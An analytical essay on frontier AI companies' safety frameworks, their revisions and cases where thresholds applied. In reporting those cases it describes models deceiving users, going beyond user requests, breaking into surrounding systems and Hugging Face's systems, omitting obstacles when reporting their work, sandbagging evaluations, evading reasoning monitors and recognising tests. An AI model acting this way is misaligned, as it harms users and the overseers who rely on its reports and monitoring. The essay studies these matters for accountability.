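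Fear of antitrust law seems to have discouraged some cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify attempts to copy their models, and had not discussed how to counter those attempts. But the companies have an interest in blaming the law, and Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep them from cooperating.

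Those who call the risk overstated are probably right about shared research and testing. Their argument is weaker for a binding joint pause, the kind of agreement that would do most to stop one company from taking advantage of another's restraint.

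## What the AI frameworks promise and how revisions changed them

Each AI company writes its own framework, so it can revise its promises without consulting competitors and with little antitrust risk. How much a revision matters depends on what the company had promised before, and most had not promised much.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept.

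On each criterion, a company got 0 percent if it did not mention the subject and up to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so readers can dispute any score.

Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20. A company that matched the best score among its peers on every criterion would get 51 percent. The room for improvement varies by subject:

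| Subject | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt governance practices from banks or nuclear operators, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet, which would excuse vague thresholds but not the lack of an internal auditor.

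The companies scored lowest on some of the worst dangers. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not foreseen. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6 percent.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company can earn marks for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so 34 percent is not a failing grade in the ordinary sense. Small gaps between companies' scores mean little, because some governance scores differ by up to four points between the study's main table and its discussion. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

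On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Stelling and colleagues think smaller developers may have useful practices that others could learn from, or may find it easier to publish ambitious promises that nobody presses them to carry out. Unchecked promises were also the weakness of Responsible Care in its early years.

Other organisations rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that grades AI developers, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, also places Google DeepMind above Meta. Many of the index's 33 indicators, which cover six areas, do not concern the text of a framework. Meta does better when only written commitments count, because it describes its threat scenarios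 and post-release monitoring in more detail.

### Weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In February 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had replaced that commitment with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases to a statement that it "may" do so.

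Stelling and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the table below, a safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
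| Thresholds for cyberattacks | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Safety case after release | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Reviewers | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors' models | No provision | A small increase in risk compared with competitors can help justify release |

The letters that Hollywood's trade association sent to studios in 1933 changed in the opposite direction, from advice to orders.

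Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues rightly caution that a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules. Even then, outsiders can no longer detect a breach. Anyone could try to work out whether AI progress had doubled since 2020–2024, but "historical rates" lets the company choose the period. Google DeepMind's framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four kinds of risk on SaferAI's list, including harmful manipulation, a strength these comparisons leave out.

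### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's record is easier to follow because the company keeps old versions of its framework online and describes most of its changes. In September 2023 it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

The same document contained a narrow version of an escape clause, a provision that lets a company lower its safeguards if competitors do not match them. As Williams and Freund quote it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

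Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The clause no longer required the other developer to be malicious or a catastrophe to be imminent. In return, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic's summary of the most notable changes in that version doesn't mention this one.

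Anthropic made other rules more flexible at the same time. It allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of testing, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between its current models and the next threshold, since nobody could yet calculate the right margin with confidence.

These changes followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken some of its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better compliance tracking. The lapses were minor and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but loosening a rule soon after breaking it is likely to raise some suspicion.

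Two smaller revisions followed in 2025:

- **Version 2.1 (March).** Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It gave up a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below.
- **Version 2.2 (May).** Anthropic decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It argued that dangerous users were more likely to get round a model's refusals than to obtain a stolen copy.

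The argument for version 2.2 is reasonable, but the standard became easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first had to apply it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The text of version 2.2 had opened by describing the policy as Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That sentence is gone from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main changes, several of which Williams and Freund identify, were as follows:

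- **Dropped.** Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause and the safety levels above the next one. It no longer promised on its own account to protect its models from theft by state-level attackers, and made this a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and a reference to cyber operations, without explaining why.
- **Kept.** The ASL-3 protections stayed in place, along with the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting of violations and a yearly outside review of procedures.
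- **Added.** Anthropic promised regular risk reports, which also cover some models that only its employees use, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals. It added a category for AI systems that might sabotage the work of an AI company. If it justifies a decision largely by pointing to the risks from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

The threshold for automating AI research also moved. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In version 3.0, the only such threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund point out that this had been the next, higher threshold in the old policy.

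Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes this new threshold, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

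Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic wrote version 3.0 to prepare for. Anthropic also no longer bears the burden of proof, as it did under version 2.2. It now has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, which it expects it will often lack.

### Anthropic's reasons

In explaining the change, Anthropic said that the old policy had succeeded in pushing it to build better safeguards against weapons development, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But it said that other parts of the plan had failed.

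Thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertain results persuaded few people, and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

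Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

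Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Maitland described this problem in the 1980s. However, Anthropic acknowledged in the policy itself that "this situation has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected competition to make the promise too damaging to keep.

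Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote a longer defence. According to Williams and Freund's summary, one argument for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The public could then be misled about the risk.

This is a serious problem with any rule that penalizes a company based on its own findings. Removing the penalty should make honest reporting easier, but it also reduces the effect of the reports. Anthropic could instead have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, much as Hollywood took appeals away from its producers' jury in 1934.

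### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people think its promise to pause was binding when it was not. Karnofsky described the old text as containing "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, and others replied that the commitments had been stronger than that.

The critics more accurately describe how an ordinary reader would have understood the policy. Anthropic put the commitment in the opening lines and the escape clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund report that the company did not correct people who took the promise as firm. But the footnote was public, so the promise was always conditional. Judging by the text, the promise Anthropic withdrew was weaker than most people believed, though its defenders later understated it.

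Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the escape clause gave it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They welcomed the risk reports, particularly because these cover internal models, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use.

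They still objected that other companies might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level. And if only regulation can solve the problem, they thought Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

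The objection about unconditional commitments is hard to answer. Competition may explain why a company would not promise to stop indefinitely, but a board vote would place almost no burden on it.

### Later versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April).** Anthropic stated explicitly that it could pause even when the policy did not require it, and defined the threshold for automating AI research more precisely.
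- **Version 3.2 (29 April).** The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May).** Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July).** It changed the AI research threshold again and promised to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. Complete reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff.

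A company that is free to pause is not required to, although Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Some of these revisions are hard to classify as stricter or weaker. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current threshold also covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, which is probably harder than giving significant help.

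The changes to the AI research threshold are easier to judge. Readers could have taken version 3.0 to cover a model that doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole, which would probably come later. It added in version 3.4 that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Both changes narrow the range of models that count as highly capable, and the promises to delay depend on that definition. Anthropic described the April change as minor, however, and the new definitions may well be closer to what it always meant.

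Anthropic publishes redlines, copies with every change marked, for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.4, which makes those revisions easy to check. It lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which made the largest changes. For a complete rewrite, a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would be easier to read than a redline.

The Roadmap's goals are not binding, though Anthropic tracks them publicly. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways round its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This shows that a company can keep a non-binding promise, but this one did not require Anthropic to hold back a product. The October roadmap added a plan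 to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

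The frameworks differ in what a competitor has to do and what the company owes the public in return:

| Framework | What allows weaker safeguards | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | Little specified |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
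| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Meet the four conditions above |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A small increase in risk compared with competitors | Little specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards | No clause needed, since the stronger safeguards are only recommendations | Publish its comparison with rivals and get approval from the board and the trust, if the comparison is central to the decision |

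As written, OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these. It requires an actual release, whereas Anthropic's second version allowed the company to act on a prediction. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether OpenAI has met the conditions.

Such clauses could produce the gradual rise in accepted risk that the Frontier Model Forum describes, since each company that lowers its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival should slow that rise but would not stop it.

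The 2025 revision also reduced OpenAI's thresholds to two. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI moved AI persuasion risks out of the framework and listed nuclear and radiological risks only as subjects for research. An earlier version included a team effort to identify new categories of risk, but SaferAI found no equivalent in the newer one.

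In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework again, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its new Astra model was approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and additional monitoring was using about 20 percent more computing power. When the company announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. The extra monitoring suggests that OpenAI was becoming more careful, but a new framework could either require that monitoring, despite the computing power it uses, or leave it to the company's discretion.

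### Correction, competition or clarification

A company may revise a promise because it has learned something, because competition has made the promise expensive, or because people had misunderstood what it promised. The main changes can be sorted this way, although some remain uncertain:

| Change | Most likely explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: less frequent testing | Correction | It reported that the old schedule had produced rushed tests |
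| Anthropic 2.0: wider escape clause | Competition | The clause depends on rivals' safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.0: no promise to pause | Mostly competition | It named competitors as a main reason, though the old promise was already conditional |
| Anthropic 3.1: explicit freedom to pause | Clarification | Version 3.0 had not forbidden pauses |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: comparison with rivals | Competition | The provision refers to competitors |
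| Google DeepMind 3.0: vaguer thresholds | Unclear | No clear public explanation |
| xAI, August 2025: "may" replaces firmer wording | Unclear | No clear public explanation |

Companies have an incentive to describe every change as a correction or a clarification. An outsider can test a supposed correction by asking for the evidence behind it and checking whether the company's corrections ever make its rules stricter. The best evidence about a supposed clarification is the old text and how the company described it at the time. If a company changes a rule because of competition, it should state what rivals would have to do for the old rule to return. Anthropic has published such conditions, but whether they apply depends on its own judgement of its rivals.

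The timing of a revision can also suggest why a company made it. xAI removed specific thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025, a month after it released a model that exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old AI research threshold, and two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. This timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that either company changed its framework to suit its models, since companies learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it had concluded that the model was still below the threshold.

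The most reliable way to test a revision is to apply the old and new texts to the same model. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would have required the company to show that the risks were acceptable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could release the same model after publishing its assessment of the risks and its reasons for going ahead, even if it judged the risks to be high. Anthropic has therefore abandoned the old restriction on such models, in the sense used here. It has not abandoned the restriction on models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, which still require protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

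## What AI companies did when their thresholds applied

A safety framework places little burden on a company until one of its models comes near a threshold. Six public cases since May 2025 give some idea of what companies do then. In three, Anthropic or OpenAI added safeguards or held something back. In the other three, critics accuse OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models against their own rules.

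### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic had promised to apply its ASL-3 safeguards unless it could show that a model was well below the weapons threshold. It could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky later said that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. In May 2025, at least, when in doubt, the company decided against its own commercial interest, though the promise was fairly easy to keep because the safeguards were ready.

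### OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pause development at that point while it worked out further protections.

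In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing tests compromised some systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in that incident, was Critical. It then took these steps:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work with the model that fell short of stricter security rules |
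| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

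The two-week pause probably began before OpenAI's first warning about Astra, so the threshold may not have been what stopped the training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause in the past tense only eleven days after that warning, and in September the company dated the pause to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. However, OpenAI also cited Astra's possible Critical rating as one of its reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. The effects of the threshold and the incident are hard to separate, especially for the large run.

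The threshold's effect is clearer in how OpenAI treated Astra itself. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of the model with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and applied its strictest security rules to all work on it. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of these tasks were still paused. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

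OpenAI did not keep its promise if that promise required a complete halt, because it let some Astra training continue under the new rules. If the commitment was meant to stop work that lacked adequate protection, OpenAI seems to have honoured it. Nobody outside the company decided which reading applied or when the protections were good enough.

Other accounts were less flattering. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The Financial Times had also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

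OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence so far that a company will interrupt the training of its most advanced models for safety reasons. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the large training run resumed ten days after the company announced the pause, so the episode is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if the safeguards took a year.

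### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judged that they reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently. The release had several conditions:

- **Access.** Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first. OpenAI planned to extend this to more people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
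- **Refusals.** In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Monitoring.** Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised.
- **Internal use.** A model has to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before OpenAI's own employees can use it.

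The last condition closely matches a July recommendation in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is in wide use rather than after. There is no evidence that the recommendation caused the change.

OpenAI also set traps for both models in the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result would be very reassuring if it behaved the same way when it did not suspect a test.

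OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to mention anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often overall. Both points are relevant, but OpenAI was releasing its first Critical model while monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was becoming less reliable.

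A Critical rating therefore did not keep Astra off the market for long. It mainly affected who could use the most dangerous abilities and how closely OpenAI monitored use, so in practice the threshold worked more like an age rating than like the old film seal.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

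News reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*) or delayed it (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI moved on to another version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

This case involved a finished or nearly finished product, so it was a more visible sacrifice than the August pause, but its connection to the framework is looser. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas Jain objected to how the model behaved. The two are related because OpenAI requires safeguards against unauthorised actions by any Critical model, and good behaviour is one of those safeguards. But in the reported remarks, Jain referred to a "bar" and did not name a rule the model had failed.

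OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Few customers would pay for an assistant that deceives them about its work or uses their accounts in ways they did not request. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so the company still had a new flagship to sell. The decision shows that OpenAI will drop a model that does badly in safety tests, but not that it would drop such a model if customers would have liked it.

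On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would be stricter than a rule that applies only at certain thresholds. For now, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

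### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Astra went to ordinary paying subscribers as well as businesses, universities and software developers.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI had released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI described the safeguards as its strongest yet.

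The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but worse on some. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also easier to trick at first, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies' safety reports, gives OpenAI credit for admitting the High rating but expects that monitoring a model's reasoning will soon have little value in the situations that matter most.

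The system card's highlights compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They therefore don't show how far the new model exceeded the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, or whether that standard changed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, led to a dispute about what the company's framework required. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself rather than misuse by a person. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

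OpenAI argued in its defence that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous. The Midas Project has also alleged that the release broke California law.

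OpenAI confirmed in September that it had first deployed a model treated as High in cybersecurity the previous February. The disagreement is about what the rating required, not the rating itself.

The critics have the better argument, even if the text was unclear. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that the company admits it cannot measure well, so it can avoid them as long as its tests remain poor. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in May 2025 and applied the stricter safeguards. OpenAI could have done the same, or it could have clarified the rule before the release instead of afterwards.

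OpenAI may have acted in good faith, since people who write a rule may sincerely remember a narrower purpose than its words suggest. Take-Two was in a comparable position when it hid a sex scene that the ESRB's published rules did not clearly cover. But the ESRB was separate from Take-Two and could change the game's rating and then close the gap in its rules, while OpenAI both wrote its rule and decided what it meant.

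### Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think

In its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Gallagher, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini 3 model reason for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

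The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run further evaluations, which gave no reason to hold the update back. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean people had used an unannounced model for seven days.

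The rise in performance looks material, but it makes the case for a new model seem stronger than it is. Deep Think uses more computation on each answer than Gemini 3 Pro does, which can raise a score even if the underlying model is unchanged. A better score on abstract puzzles also does not show that a model has become more dangerous, although it is a good reason to check.

The evidence of a breach is therefore weaker than for GPT-5.3-Codex. The quoted promise was to carry out evaluations, and Google says it did. If so, it kept the promise as written, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside Google could see the results. Google's first answer makes its claim harder to believe, because if it had just completed new tests, it could have said so then.

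### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 xAI set an unusually precise limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test.

According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. She objects that the danger of losing control of a model may be greater when it writes and runs code than when it only answers questions. Her criticism is fair, since a programmer may let a coding model take many steps before checking the results. Such a model might reasonably need a different test, but xAI would have had to set one before releasing the model.

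This is the clearest breach of the three, because the limit was a number and the model exceeded it by a wide margin. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. That was within the limit, but so close to it that a slightly different set of questions might have put the model over.

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view of xAI's framework as a whole. Its index found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, and concluded that such thresholds are effectively non-binding. A panel of seven experts gave xAI an F overall in July 2026.

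Outsiders can more easily show that a company broke a rule when the rule is precise. Critics needed only two published numbers to make their case against xAI, but they had to argue about wording in OpenAI's case and about the identity of a model in Google's. If companies learn that vague promises cause less embarrassment, public criticism could discourage them from setting thresholds that outsiders can check.

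### Scores on the White House commitments

Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct, using a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments.

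The sixteen companies scored just over 50 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero.

The SaferAI study described earlier graded what companies promised to do, whereas this one looked for signs that they had done it, but it could only count what companies chose to reveal. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this would score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The 17 percent is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. OpenAI's high score has the same limitation, and it came before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

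The study recommends that companies disclose verifiable information about how they meet each commitment. For security commitments, an independent inspector could confirm that protections exist without publishing the details.

### Decisions that outsiders never see

Companies kept their promises in about half of these cases, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often they do so overall. The Midas Project looks for weakened and broken commitments, and nobody keeps a similar list of models that companies quietly delayed, retrained or abandoned because of a safety test. Even the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra might have stayed private, since Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

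Some breaches must go unnoticed by outsiders. They could compare xAI's score with its limit because the company published both, but they cannot do this for a test that a company never ran or a model that only its employees use. The most important decision may be that a model has not reached a threshold, and companies usually decide this without announcing it.

Companies may benefit from publicising their restraint. OpenAI presented the August pause as evidence that it was "pacing" its development, a word that several leading companies had adopted in a joint public letter. The restraint the public hears about may therefore not be typical, although the possible benefit to OpenAI does not make its pause insincere.

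We also cannot observe what a company would have done without its framework. OpenAI might have tightened its security after the Hugging Face incident regardless of its policy, and it might have dropped a deceptive model simply to protect its reputation. Internal records showing who cited the framework and whether it changed any decisions would be better evidence than the public announcements.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

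Employees can fill some of these gaps by talking to outside evaluators, within limits the company sets. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides gave the Associated Press different reasons for the dismissals (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

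The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

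Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the communications. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, because staff may not know exactly what they are allowed to share. In August OpenAI had promised to have selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Such tests are more useful when the company's researchers can speak frankly about a model's weaknesses, so a published rule on what they may share would help both sides.

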